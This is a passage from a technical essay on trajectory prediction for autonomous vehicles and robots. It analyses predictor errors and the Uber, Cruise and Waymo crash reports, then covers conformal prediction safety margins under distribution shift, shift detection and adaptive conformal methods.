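SGNet's error was about a third of constant velocity's on the annotated tracks and about four fifths on the detected ones, where PECNet's advantage almost disappeared. (The 0.52 m for constant velocity is higher than the 0.39 m Schöller and colleagues measured on the same recordings, but the learned models' advantage shrinks with either figure.) Tracking errors don't explain all of the change, because the city was also new to the models, they had fewer guesses, and many pedestrians in Tartu were standing still. The tracker also supplied the "true" future positions, so its errors affect both the models' inputs and the positions used to score their predictions.

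Zabolotnii and colleagues replayed a single scene 20 times with each predictor. The standard deviation of the constant-velocity predictor's error was 3.5% of the mean, even though that predictor makes no random choices. This variation must come from the rest of the system, where small delays between software modules change which data arrive in time. A difference of a few per cent between predictors on such tracks is therefore weak evidence that one is more accurate.

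They also gave the models shorter histories without retraining them. These are the errors for the best of five guesses.

| Predictor | 2 positions | 4 positions | 8 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PECNet | 2.04 m | 1.82 m | 1.64 m |
| SGNet | 2.19 m | 1.48 m | 1.39 m |
| GATraj | 1.28 m | 1.17 m | 1.13 m |
| MUSE-VAE | 1.91 m | 1.96 m | 1.91 m |

SGNet's error was 58% higher with two observed positions than with eight. The error of MUSE-VAE, which also uses a map, hardly changed, but it was the highest of the four with all eight positions. With two positions, only GATraj had a lower error than constant velocity (1.61 m), and GATraj was allowed five predictions rather than one.

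### Swapped identities and wrong types

Suppose two people walk side by side, 1 m apart, and the tracker swaps their labels in the latest frame. Each track now ends with a sideways jump of 1 m. A constant-velocity forecast repeats the jump at every step and places each person 12 m to the side at step 12. One frame later, the latest displacement is normal and the forecast recovers. Averaging velocity over eight positions reduces the error to 1.7 m but makes it last for seven frames.

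The limits that made SVR and LSTMs fall short for the runner help here. The jump looks like a speed of 2.8 m/s, so a Gaussian SVR trained on walkers mostly returns to its constant, and an LSTM can't forecast more than its maximum displacement. But because an LSTM has memory, it may forecast that one of the two will stop if the other had been slowing down for the kerb.

A wrong object type can cause errors when the predictor uses it to estimate how an agent will move. For example, a cyclist usually follows the lane, whereas a pedestrian may cross it. A constant-velocity model does not use the type, so it avoids this error.

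### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published a detailed account of what the software did.

Uber's system forecast an object's path from its previous positions and a typical goal for its type. For a vehicle or bicycle in a lane, the goal was usually to travel along that lane. The system assigned no goal to unknown objects and predicted that they would stay where they were. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the object's previous positions.

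| Time before impact | Type assigned | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown | Stays still |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 1.5 s | Unknown | Stays still, partly in the SUV's lane |
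| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The sensors had the pedestrian in view for more than five seconds, but each time the system changed her object type, it discarded the tracking history that showed she was crossing. Even at 3.9 and 2.5 s, when the type had stayed the same long enough for the system to use some history, it forecast that she would travel along the lane, as the assigned goal implied. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system never classified her as a pedestrian and was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

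At 1.5 s the system predicted that she would stay still, so it planned to steer around her to the right, the side she was walking towards. Within 0.3 s that plan was no longer possible. The software then held back its braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it was worried about false alarms.

The SUV was 74 m from the point of impact 3.9 s before the collision, travelling at 20 m/s. Uber's software limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it build up by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, the SUV needed about 42 m to stop, so it had enough room. By then, a constant-velocity forecast would probably have shown the pedestrian crossing into the SUV's path, because it needs only two positions and no object type.

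Uber later changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its type changes. It replayed the sensor data through a September 2018 version and told investigators that the new system correctly classified the pedestrian 4.5 s before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking with more than 4 s left. The new version included other changes, so Uber's simulation doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the history. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the backup driver's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was visually distracted, The Nation Thailand reports.

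### A bus and a towed pickup

In March 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the car first detected both sections of the bus. As the bus pulled out into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one. The bus was slowing down, but the system predicted that the rear section would follow the hidden front section forward, so the car braked too late.

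This is a missing-data error. Extrapolating an agent's motion through a gap in the data is normal practice, but here the car's software gave more weight to the assumed motion of the hidden part than to the observed motion of the visible part. Cruise updated its software two days after the crash and recalled all 300 affected systems. It knew of no other collision with the same cause.

In December 2023 in Phoenix, a Waymo car came up behind a pickup that was in plain view and hit it. A tow truck was driving straight along a centre turn lane, pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) acknowledges that the system may have incorrectly predicted the towed vehicle's motion. In a public statement, Waymo (2024) blamed the "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the pickup.

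Waymo doesn't explain how its predictor used orientation. A vehicle's heading is normally a good guide to where it will go next, and several of the predictors described earlier rotate their inputs to match it. But a pickup travelling backwards moves in the opposite direction to its heading. A forecast based only on recent positions would have been unaffected.

A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody, but they show that forecast errors across a fleet aren't independent, because cars with the same software can make the same mistake in the same situation. A rare configuration can therefore cause several crashes before anyone updates the software. Waymo began its update nine days after the collisions, and the recall covered 444 vehicles.

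Recalls of self-driving software can also be unrelated to forecasting. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop.

The three crashes are not evidence for or against ARIMA models, support vector machines, RNNs or LSTMs. The NTSB describes the inputs and rules of Uber's predictor but not the type of model, and neither Cruise nor Waymo names theirs. The official recall forms for the bus and pickup crashes list "NR" (not reported) under "Description of the Cause".

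## Safety guarantees built on past prediction errors

*Conformal prediction* sets a planner's safety margin from the predictor's errors on recorded tracks. Engineers choose the probability that the margin will be large enough. This guarantee doesn't depend on the shape of the error distribution, but it assumes that agents in deployment behave like those in the recordings.

### The conformal radius

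Suppose engineers keep K recorded tracks out of training. These tracks are the *calibration data*. The engineers run the predictor on each one, measure its displacement error at one future step, and sort the K errors from smallest to largest. They then choose an acceptable failure probability δ and take the p-th smallest error, where

p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. This error is the *radius*, C. A circle of radius C around a new forecast position will contain the agent's true position with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

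The proof is a counting argument. If the new case is no different from the K earlier ones, its unknown error is equally likely to take any of the K + 1 places in the sorted list of all the errors. The chance that it is among the p smallest is therefore p/(K + 1), and the formula gives the smallest p that makes this chance at least 1 − δ. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) derives the rule in the same way.

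With 100 tracks and δ = 0.05, p is 96. Predictor B from the section on error measures, with errors of 0.5 m in 95 cases and 8 m in five, would therefore have a radius of 8 m. If the calibration set is too small, the method sets the radius to infinity. With 18 tracks and the same δ, for example, p is 19, but there are only 18 errors.

The proof assumes that the K + 1 cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probability of seeing them. Independent cases from one distribution meet this condition, but errors on the predictor's own training tracks are not exchangeable with new errors, because training has made them smaller. Overlapping windows from the same track are not independent, so 2,000 windows cut from the tracks of 40 pedestrians provide much less evidence about a 41st pedestrian than 2,000 independent cases would.

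*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) points out that the guarantee is also an average over all agents. Suppose 3% of the pedestrians at a kerb stop suddenly and the predictor never predicts it. A 95% region can then fail for everyone who stops, as long as it holds for everyone who keeps walking.

A partial remedy is to let the radius depend on the observed track. Zhao and colleagues suggest training a second model to estimate the size of the error, then dividing each calibration error by that estimate before sorting. If the resulting scaled radius is 1.5 and the second model predicts an error of 0.2 m for a steady walker and 1 m for someone near a kerb, multiplying gives regions with radii of 0.3 m and 1.5 m. The guarantee still holds only on average, but the wider regions go to the cases with larger predicted errors.

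### Covering every step of a drive

A planner needs prediction regions that hold at every step. If each of T regions fails with probability at most δ/T, then by Boole's inequality the probability that any of them fails is at most T × δ/T = δ, whether or not the failures are independent. Lindemann and colleagues use this bound in the controller described in the first section. At each step they calibrate on the largest error among the pedestrians, so a single radius covers all of them.

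The controller adds the radius of the prediction region to its safety distance. If the robot must stay 0.5 m from every pedestrian and the radius is 0.8 m, the controller accepts only positions at least 1.3 m from each pedestrian's forecast position. The robot then stays at least 0.5 m from any pedestrian who is within 0.8 m of their forecast position.

When the robot replans at every step, the guarantee for the whole drive depends only on the regions one step ahead, because the latest plan always covers the robot's next move. The regions further ahead still matter, since the robot needs a path it can continue on. The proof assumes that the controller finds a path that satisfies all the constraints every time it plans, but if the radii are too large, there may be no such path. Researchers call this the robot freezing problem, because a robot that finds no safe path may stop.

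Dividing δ over many steps makes the radius depend on the most extreme errors. In the first test by Lindemann and colleagues, K was 2,000, δ was 0.05 and T was 20, so each step had a failure probability of 0.0025:

p = ⌈2,001 × 0.9975⌉ = 1,996.

Only four of the 2,000 calibration errors were larger than this radius. For a single step with δ = 0.05, p would have been 1,901. A radius this far into the tail depends on a few rare tracks. It fails in 0.25% of cases on average, but the true rate is typically about 0.11 percentage points higher or lower, depending on which 2,000 tracks are used for calibration.

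T is the number of steps in the whole drive, not in one forecast. At two forecasts a second, an hour's drive has 7,200 steps. With δ = 0.05, a finite radius would require at least 143,999 calibration trajectories, and the guarantee would still allow one drive in 20 to break the safety distance.

### Tests with simulated pedestrians

The first test simulated three pedestrians with a program called ORCA for 20 steps of an eighth of a second each. The pedestrians stayed inside all the regions in 498 of 500 test cases, or 99.6%, well above the guaranteed 95%. Part of the difference comes from Boole's inequality, which adds up failure probabilities as if no two failures ever occurred together. At 0.25% per step, 500 cases of 20 steps should contain about 25 misses. If each miss fell in a different case, 25 cases would fail, but a pedestrian who turns unexpectedly is likely to be outside several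 regions in a row, so fewer cases fail.

In the second test, a car drove through an intersection for 30 seconds in CARLA, a driving simulator. It broke the safety constraint in 1 of 100 runs, and the one-step-ahead prediction regions were valid 99.985% of the time. One failure in 100 runs is consistent with a true failure rate from almost zero to about 5.4%.

The CARLA result is also not a strict test of the proof. The drive had 60 steps, but Lindemann and colleagues divided δ by 30 because they had only 1,500 calibration trajectories. By Boole's inequality, that guarantees 90% for the full drive instead of 95%. It made the radius the second largest of the 1,500 errors, whereas dividing by 60 would have made it the largest. For each number of steps ahead, they also used the smallest radius found at any time. They let the planner relax the safety margin when it could not otherwise find a path,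 because their simple car model did not match CARLA's.

In both tests, the calibration and test pedestrians came from the same simulated scene, so neither result measures what happens under distribution shift.

### How much coverage a shift can remove

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. One possible event is "the error is at most C". If this event had a probability of at least 1 − δ under the calibration conditions, and the distance between the old and new error distributions is ε, then

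coverage after the shift ≥ 1 − δ − ε.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) starts from this bound. With a distance of 0.10, a 95% region may cover only 85% of cases.

Predictor B's coverage can fall by the full distance between the two error distributions. With δ = 0.1 and its 100 errors as calibration data, p is 91 and the radius is 0.5 m, which covers 95% of cases. If the hard cases then rise from 5% to 15%, the distance is 0.10 and coverage falls to 85%. Other shifts do less harm. For example, if hard cases became rarer, the distance would also be above zero, but coverage would rise.

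Total variation distance can also be large for reasons that barely affect coverage. Suppose the software rounds calibration errors to whole centimetres but doesn't round later errors. The event "the error is a whole number of centimetres" goes from certain to practically impossible, so the distance is 1, although coverage hardly changes. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which compares only the probabilities of falling below a threshold. Coverage depends only on these probabilities, because an error is covered when it falls within the radius. In one of the paper's examples, a bound based on total variation allows coverage to fall by 2, which guarantees nothing because coverage can't exceed 1, while the new bound supports a 90% interval.

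Some calibration tracks may resemble deployment conditions more than others. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives each calibration case a weight and bounds the coverage loss by a weighted sum of total variation distances. For a car that will drive in winter, engineers could reduce this sum by giving summer recordings less weight. However, the radius would then depend on fewer tracks, and the engineers would need to know in advance which recordings differ most from deployment.

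### Robust conformal prediction

If a shift can remove ε of coverage, engineers can add ε beforehand. Zhao and colleagues do this with an existing method called *robust conformal prediction*. It uses a function g(β), the lowest coverage a region could have after the shift if its coverage was β before. For total variation distance,

g(β) = max(0, β − ε).

To keep a coverage of 1 − δ after the shift, the region therefore needs 1 − δ + ε before it, and the rank becomes

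p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ + ε)⌉.

In the aircraft example, δ is 0.2, ε is 0.142 and K is 2,000. The ordinary rank is ⌈2,001 × 0.8⌉ = 1,601, and the robust rank is ⌈2,001 × 0.942⌉ = 1,885. The number of calibration errors larger than the radius therefore falls from 399 to 115. For normally distributed errors in one coordinate, the radius would grow by about 48%, but it could grow much more if large errors are more common than in a normal distribution.

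The next table shows how the rank changes with the distance for a 95% guarantee.

| Distance ε | Rank among 2,000 errors | Calibration errors above the radius | Fewest tracks for a finite radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,901 | 99 | 19 |
| 0.02 | 1,941 | 59 | 33 |
| 0.04 | 1,981 | 19 | 99 |
| 0.049 | 1,999 | 1 | 999 |
| 0.05 or more | None (infinite radius) | None | No number is enough |

The radius becomes infinite once ε reaches δ. A shift of 0.05 could replace 5% of the cases with ones whose errors are larger than any in the calibration data. Collecting more data under the old conditions can't reveal how large those errors would be.

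Splitting the risk over T steps makes this limit much stricter. Each region can then fail with probability at most δ/T, so its radius becomes infinite once ε reaches δ/T. For the controller with δ = 0.05 and T = 20, the limit is 0.0025, so robust conformal prediction could not protect that controller from a shift that changed even one trajectory in 400.

Zhao and colleagues avoid the split by giving each trajectory a single score:

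score = the largest value of e(k)/α(k) over all future steps k.

Here e(k) is the displacement error at step k, and α(k) is the largest error at that step in a separate set of tracks. Suppose α is 0.2 m at the first step and 2 m at the last. A forecast with errors of 0.1 m and 1.4 m at those steps has ratios e(k)/α(k) of 0.5 and 0.7, so its score is 0.7 if no other step has a higher ratio. The conformal rule then gives one number C for the scores, and the radius at step k is C × α(k). With K = 2,000, δ = 0.05 and no shift, the rank is 1,901 instead of 1,996, and the method can tolerate any distance below 0.05. A poor choice of α makes some regions wider than necessary, but the guarantee still holds. *Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis among Uncontrollable Dynamic Agents with Conformal Prediction* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) also takes the maximum over all agents.

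The method also works with other measures of distance. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the radius can remain finite for any finite shift, given enough calibration data. But this divergence is infinite if some deployment trajectories could not have occurred under the calibration conditions, for example if someone runs during deployment but the calibration distribution contains only walkers.

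### Tests on an aircraft, a robot arm and drones

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on requirements written in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for conditions that must hold over time. In these tests, the error is usually how much the forecast overstates how safely the system meets its requirement. They compared the method with the ordinary one by Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, which does not correct for distribution shift.

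The first test used a simulated F-16 aircraft that had to stay at least 60 ft above the ground. Zhao and colleagues took one simulated flight and added random noise to the height at every time step. The noise had a standard deviation of 3 ft in the calibration data and 3.5 ft in deployment. An LSTM took the flight up to step 100 as input and forecast the next five steps. They repeated the experiment 50 times, each time with 2,000 calibration flights and 100 test flights. Of the two methods, only the robust one reached the target coverage of 80%.

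They also tried more cautious versions, including one with a radius for every step. Those reached 80% even without the correction because their regions were already wider than necessary, so the correction mattered most for the method that had the least excess coverage.

In the second test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a box, show it to a human inspector at a moderate speed and put it down. For calibration, the box started somewhere in a square with 20 cm sides. For deployment, Zhao and colleagues moved the square by 1 cm in each of two directions. The old and new squares share 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of their area, so the total variation distance between the start positions is 0.0975, or about 0.10.

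The estimated distance between the error distributions was smaller, 0.051 in one version of the test and 0.076 in another. With 1,500 calibration runs and δ = 0.2, a distance of 0.051 raises the rank from 1,201 to 1,278. The versions with a distance of 0.076 exceeded the 80% target.

When the distance is measured between start positions, a small movement can push it above the tolerance δ. If the square moved by 2.2 cm in each direction, the distance would be 0.208, above the δ of 0.2. For a 95% guarantee, 6 mm would be enough to exceed δ. A radius based on these distances would be infinite, even though the robot's forecasts might hardly get worse.

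The third test comes from a 2025 extension by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*. A swarm of five simulated drones flew among 14 obstacles, and the researchers lowered its reference speed from 6 to 5.9. For a requirement on one drone's flight, the estimated distance between error distributions was 0.172. With 500 calibration runs and δ = 0.2, this distance raises the rank from 401 to 487. A speed change of less than 2% thus produced 86% of the permitted shift. Over 50 repetitions, the robust method's coverage was centred above the 80% target. When the requirement also included communication between the drones, the uncorrected method's coverage fell below the target.

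### Why the choice of predictor matters

The coverage bound depends on the shift in errors, which is never larger than the shift in trajectories. For a fixed predictor, each error is calculated from a trajectory, so any event about errors is also an event about trajectories. If the probability of every event about trajectories changes by at most ε, the same is true of every event about errors. This is the *data processing inequality*, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the same step in its proofs.

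The two distances can differ greatly. In the F-16 test, the noise was independent at each of 106 time steps, so someone who saw all 106 heights could often tell which noise level had produced them. The distance between the trajectory distributions is about 0.74, and with δ = 0.2, a radius based on that distance would be infinite. The test was possible only because Zhao and colleagues measured the distance between the error distributions, for which they used 0.142.

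How much a shift in trajectories changes the prediction errors depends on the predictor. Suppose everyone in the calibration data walks east and everyone in deployment walks north, but they otherwise move in the same way. The distance between the trajectory distributions is 1. With a constant-velocity model, rotating a track by 90° rotates its forecast by the same angle, so every displacement error stays the same. The distance between the error distributions is therefore 0, and the original radius remains valid without correction.

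An LSTM that receives absolute positions has no such protection, and it made large errors on the Hotel scene as a result. In the worst case, almost all of its errors after a rotation could be larger than any in the calibration data, and the distance would then be close to 1. Giving the LSTM inputs relative to the agent's position and heading, as Zhang did for roundabouts, would solve this particular problem.

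Predicting constant velocity doesn't protect against every shift. In the earlier kerb example, the share of pedestrians who stop rises from 10% to 30%, and those are the pedestrians the method gets wrong. The distributions of trajectories and errors therefore both shift by 0.20, which makes the radius infinite for a 95% guarantee and even for an 80% one.

Stable errors are also of little use if they are large, so predictors are best compared by their radius after the correction. Suppose a learned predictor has 90% of its errors below 1.0 m and 99% below 2.5 m, while constant velocity has 90% below 1.4 m and 92% below 1.5 m. For a 90% guarantee without a shift, the learned predictor has the smaller radius, 1.0 m against 1.4 m. If the expected shift moves the learned predictor's errors by 0.09 and constant velocity's by 0.02, the robust radii are about 2.5 m and 1.5 m, so the robot could pass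 closer to people with constant velocity, even though it is the less accurate predictor.

There is little direct evidence about which predictors have the most stable errors. In the drone study, Zhao and colleagues compared an LSTM, a transformer and a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters along the whole sequence. With a target of 70%, the most direct method covered 78% of cases with the LSTM, 69% with the convolutional network and 87% with the transformer. Each figure comes from one experiment of 100 test runs, so the 69% could easily have fallen below the target by chance. The transformer had the largest errors and gave the most cautious results.

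However, the researchers estimated a distance for each predictor and then used the largest, 0.217, for all three. They don't report the separate estimates, so readers can't tell which predictor's errors shifted least. Neither the 2025 paper nor the earlier one tests an SVM or an ARIMA model.

### Choosing the bound before deployment

The main objection to robust conformal prediction is that engineers must know ε before deployment, when they have not yet seen the new conditions. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* calls it impractical to estimate the total variation distance without knowing the probability densities of both distributions.

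Zhao and colleagues estimated ε using data from the deployment conditions. For the robot arm, they took 800 trajectories from each set, fitted smooth density curves to the errors and calculated the difference between the curves. Engineers who already had 800 deployment trajectories could use them as calibration data instead. With δ = 0.2, the ordinary rule would take the 641st smallest error and give a valid guarantee without estimating ε.

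The arm experiment also reused some data. It drew the 800 deployment trajectories for the estimate and the 200 for each test from one pool of 934, so at least 66 trajectories in each test had also helped to set ε. The tests therefore support the correction when ε is about right, but they don't show that anyone could have chosen a suitable value in advance.

Zhao and colleagues reply that they estimated ε only to validate the method. The 2025 paper acknowledges that ε is often not known exactly beforehand and treats it as a parameter that makes the system more robust. Both papers compare this with robust control, in which engineers choose a range of disturbances and prove that the system can handle all of them. Coverage is then guaranteed to be at least 1 − δ only if the deployment's distance from the calibration conditions is no more than ε.

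A conditional guarantee is better than assuming that conditions will never change, and the correction helps even when ε is too small. If engineers aim for 95% coverage and allow for a distance of 0.03, but the actual distance is 0.10, coverage can fall to 88%, compared with 85% without the correction.

But ε is harder to choose than most limits in robust control. An engineer can decide that a robot arm will carry up to 5 kg and then weigh each load, but total variation distance has no comparable physical meaning. Moving a box by 1 cm in two directions gave a distance of about 0.10 between the distributions of start positions, while slowing a drone by less than 2% gave 0.172 between the distributions of errors. Turning a street by 90° can give anything from 0 to almost 1, depending on the predictor.

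*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* estimates the loss of coverage from unlabelled data, which are easier to collect than labelled data. For a trajectory predictor, these would be observed tracks without their futures. They could show that people in a new town walk faster, but not that a new priority rule makes people step off the kerb after approaching it in the same way as before.

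Engineers can also hold out one recorded city at a time and measure how far the predictor's errors shift there. The largest shift is a sensible first value for the radius ε, but a new city may differ more than any recorded one. Once the car is driving there, it can compare each forecast with what happened a few seconds later and adjust ε, though by then it has already relied on the first value.

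## Detecting and correcting for shift during operation

A car driving in a new town can use its recent forecast errors to raise an alarm or adjust its safety margins. Some alarms need only the observed tracks, so they can sound before a forecast fails.

### Adding up one-step errors

An ARIMA model makes a new one-step forecast at every step, so in the pedestrian setting it produces a new error every 0.4 s. A *cumulative sum* test adds these errors up, so that several moderate errors in the same direction can trigger an alarm. Let z(t) be how far a pedestrian falls short of the latest one-step forecast, divided by the model's standard deviation σ. The test computes

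S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. The constant k keeps ordinary noise from building up. A second sum covers errors in the other direction.

The pedestrian in the ARIMA section slowed evenly to a halt over five steps. With σ = 0.05 m, she falls 2.08 standard deviations short of the constant-velocity forecast at each step. If k is 0.5 and h is 5, the sum is 1.58 after the first step, then 3.16, 4.74 and 6.32, so the alarm comes at the fourth step, 0.4 s before she stops. A test that requires a single error of three standard deviations would miss her.

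If the errors are independent and normally distributed, these settings produce a false alarm about every 465 steps. That is one every three minutes for a single pedestrian, or every nine seconds with 20 pedestrians in view. Raising h to 8 makes false alarms much rarer, but the slowing pedestrian's sum peaks at 7.9, so the test no longer detects her.

The test responds only to shifts that make the model's forecasts worse. A constant-velocity model predicts a steady runner without error, so the test correctly raises no alarm. The ARIMA(1,1,0) model fitted to walkers predicts positions 0.108 m short of the runner at every step, and the test raises an alarm at the fourth step.

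To detect a change in how a whole crowd behaves, the sum must include many people. In the kerb example, the share of pedestrians who stop rises from 10% to 30%. Suppose a test adds ln(0.3/0.1) = 1.10 for each person who stops and ln(0.7/0.9) = −0.25 for each who walks on, keeps the sum at or above zero, and raises an alarm when it reaches 5. After the change, the sum grows by about 0.15 per person, so the alarm comes after roughly 30 people. Such a test can detect a changed link between past and future, but only after many forecasts have failed.

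### Distance from the training data

A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel already computes how similar a new case is to its stored examples, so an alarm can be set to go off when the largest kernel value is too low. In the regression example, with γ = 2, a threshold of 0.1 would trigger the alarm for anyone more than about 1.1 m/s faster than the fastest support vector. The alarm would flag the runner as soon as the tracker had measured their speed, before any forecast had failed.

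An SVM classifier stores mainly the training examples near its decision boundary, so an ordinary driver far from that boundary may look unfamiliar when compared with them. A *one-class* SVM avoids this by learning a boundary around the training data as a whole.

Distance is also a poor measure of how large the forecast error will be. A support vector regression model that only corrects a constant-velocity forecast can predict the runner's path well even though the runner sets off the alarm. Distance does not reveal a new priority rule that leaves people's observed tracks unchanged.

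### Forecasting part of the past

In *Forecasting the Past*, De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026) test a neural predictor on a trajectory that the car has already observed. They split this trajectory in half and stretch the first half by interpolation to the usual input length. The predictor's encoder processes the stretched half, and a new decoder forecasts the second half. They train only this decoder, so the predictor's normal forecasts stay the same.

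In operation, the software compares the forecast of the second half with what the agent did and computes the loss, a negative log-likelihood. The alarm score is the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the inputs to the decoder's last layer. It roughly measures how strongly the loss would respond to a small change in those inputs.

De Vita and colleagues report results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen shifted scene scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. The Shifts driving dataset has 388,406 training scenes, and its test scenes include two new cities (Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv) and rain, sleet and snow. On this dataset, the gradient score reached 71.0%, compared with 56.8% for the best earlier method.

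The loss itself reached only 51.0%, so the new cities and weather were apparently not much harder to forecast on this half-track task than familiar conditions. A high gradient score therefore doesn't necessarily mean a large forecast error. The experiments measure only how well the score separates new scenes from familiar ones.

For Argoverse 1, the researchers removed one kind of behaviour from the training data and tried to detect it in the test data. In the high-speed case, they removed every track with a top speed above the median. The other baselines were an isolation forest and a kernel density estimate.

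| Behaviour removed from training | One-class SVM | Better of the other two baselines | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right turns | 56.4% | 61.0% | 71.3% |
| Left turns | 52.8% | 55.2% | 70.3% |
| High speeds | 61.6% | 70.8% | 79.2% |

On Argoverse, however, the unfamiliar tracks often had lower gradients than the familiar ones, the reverse of the result on Shifts. De Vita and colleagues suspect that training didn't converge properly after they removed so much data, and they report that the results varied more between runs. Engineers can't set an alarm threshold without knowing in advance which way the score will move.

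The method did much better at predicting crashes in a simulator called Highway. After training on 10,000 collision-free drives, it had to distinguish 1,000 safe drives from 1,000 that ended in a collision, using its score one second before impact. The AUROC was 99.9% for merging, 96.1% at intersections and 95.8% at roundabouts. The best baseline reached 67.9% at intersections. Computing the score took only 3 to 4 ms.

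### Delay and false alarms on the road

The share of shifted scenes a detector catches depends on its alarm threshold as well as its AUROC. For a rough conversion, suppose the scores of familiar and shifted scenes follow normal distributions of equal width. If engineers accept false alarms in 5% of familiar scenes, a detector with an AUROC of 71% catches about 19% of shifted scenes, and one with an AUROC of 96.1% catches about 80%. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector with the higher AUROC catches about 57%.

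Even a 1% false alarm rate is high for a car that checks for shift twice a second, since 7,200 checks an hour would produce 72 false alarms. Braking hard each time would endanger the traffic behind. Slowing down a little or widening the safety margin is a more reasonable response to an alarm that is usually wrong. Ignoring alarms for a while is also risky, as with Uber's one-second braking delay in the Tempe crash.

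A one-second warning is also very short. A car travelling at 14 m/s covers 14 m in that second, and it needs the same distance to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s². It can only just avoid a stationary obstacle, and only if full braking begins immediately.

### Adjusting the region after every forecast

Adaptive conformal prediction changes the prediction region directly instead of waiting for an alarm. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed failure probability in the conformal rule with a working value δ(t), which the software updates after each forecast:

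δ(t+1) = δ(t) + η × (δ − miss(t)).

Here δ is the target, η is the step size, and miss(t) is 1 if the true position fell outside the region and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers δ(t), which enlarges the next region, and a success raises δ(t) slightly, which shrinks it.

With δ = 0.05 and η = 0.01, a miss lowers the working value by 0.0095 and a success raises it by 0.0005, so 19 successes cancel one miss. With 100 calibration errors, the radius starts as the 96th smallest error. It becomes the 97th after one miss and the 100th after four in a row. After five in a row, the rank is 101, which makes the radius infinite. The calibration errors can also come from a sliding window of recent forecasts, so that they reflect changing conditions.

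For any sequence of events, Gibbs and Candès prove that after T steps

|average miss rate − δ| ≤ ( max(δ(1), 1 − δ(1)) + η ) / (Tη).

With a target miss rate of 5%, a step size of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, the right-hand side is (0.95 + 0.01)/10 = 0.096, so the inequality guarantees only that the average miss rate stays below 14.6%.

The same proof actually gives a much better limit on misses. The larger term in the inequality comes from the possibility of too few misses, which isn't a safety problem. Adding up all the updates gives

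δ(T+1) = δ(1) + η × (Tδ − number of misses).

The working value can't fall below −η, because once it is negative the radius is infinite and the next forecast can't miss. The number of misses in 1,000 steps is therefore at most 50 + (0.05 + 0.01)/0.01 = 56, or 5.6%.

The proof requires the planner to accept an infinite region, which can make the robot stop, and stopping in the middle of a junction isn't necessarily safe. If engineers cap the region's radius to keep the robot moving, misses can continue and the proof no longer applies.

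A larger step size tightens the bound and speeds up the response, but makes the radius fluctuate more. Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 to forecast the volatility of share prices. A fixed conformal method failed to cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae's shares in the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method's coverage stayed close to 90%. But they measured that coverage over two-year windows, which could conceal a week of very poor coverage.

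### Why an average doesn't protect one encounter

Suppose a delivery robot makes two forecasts a second, and everyone around it stands still for the first 950 steps, or nearly eight minutes. A constant velocity model forecasts their positions perfectly, so there are no misses however small the prediction region gets. By the end of those steps, δ(t) has risen from 0.05 to 0.525, and the region's radius covers only about half of the original calibration errors.

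The robot then reaches a busy crossing, and all 50 remaining forecasts miss. δ(t) is still 0.05 after the last miss, so the radius never becomes infinite. The average miss rate is exactly 5%, as intended, but the region failed for all 25 seconds when the robot needed it. The quiet stretch also made the region smaller just before the crossing. A sliding window would have made this worse by filling up with errors of zero.

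Forecasts several steps ahead add a further delay. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) compares each new position with the forecast made for it a given number of steps earlier, matching the number of steps ahead being predicted. At 0.4 s per step, the region for step 12 can therefore be adjusted using only forecasts that are at least 4.8 s old.

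### Adaptive regions among recorded pedestrians

Sheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) used this method with LSTM forecasts in *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction*. Their simulated robot crossed a grid while pedestrians followed recorded tracks from the ETH and Hotel scenes and a third, much more crowded scene called GC. The basic planner relied only on a penalty for collisions. A second planner also ruled out moves that would bring the robot within half a grid cell of a forecast position, and a third increased that distance by the size of the adaptive region.

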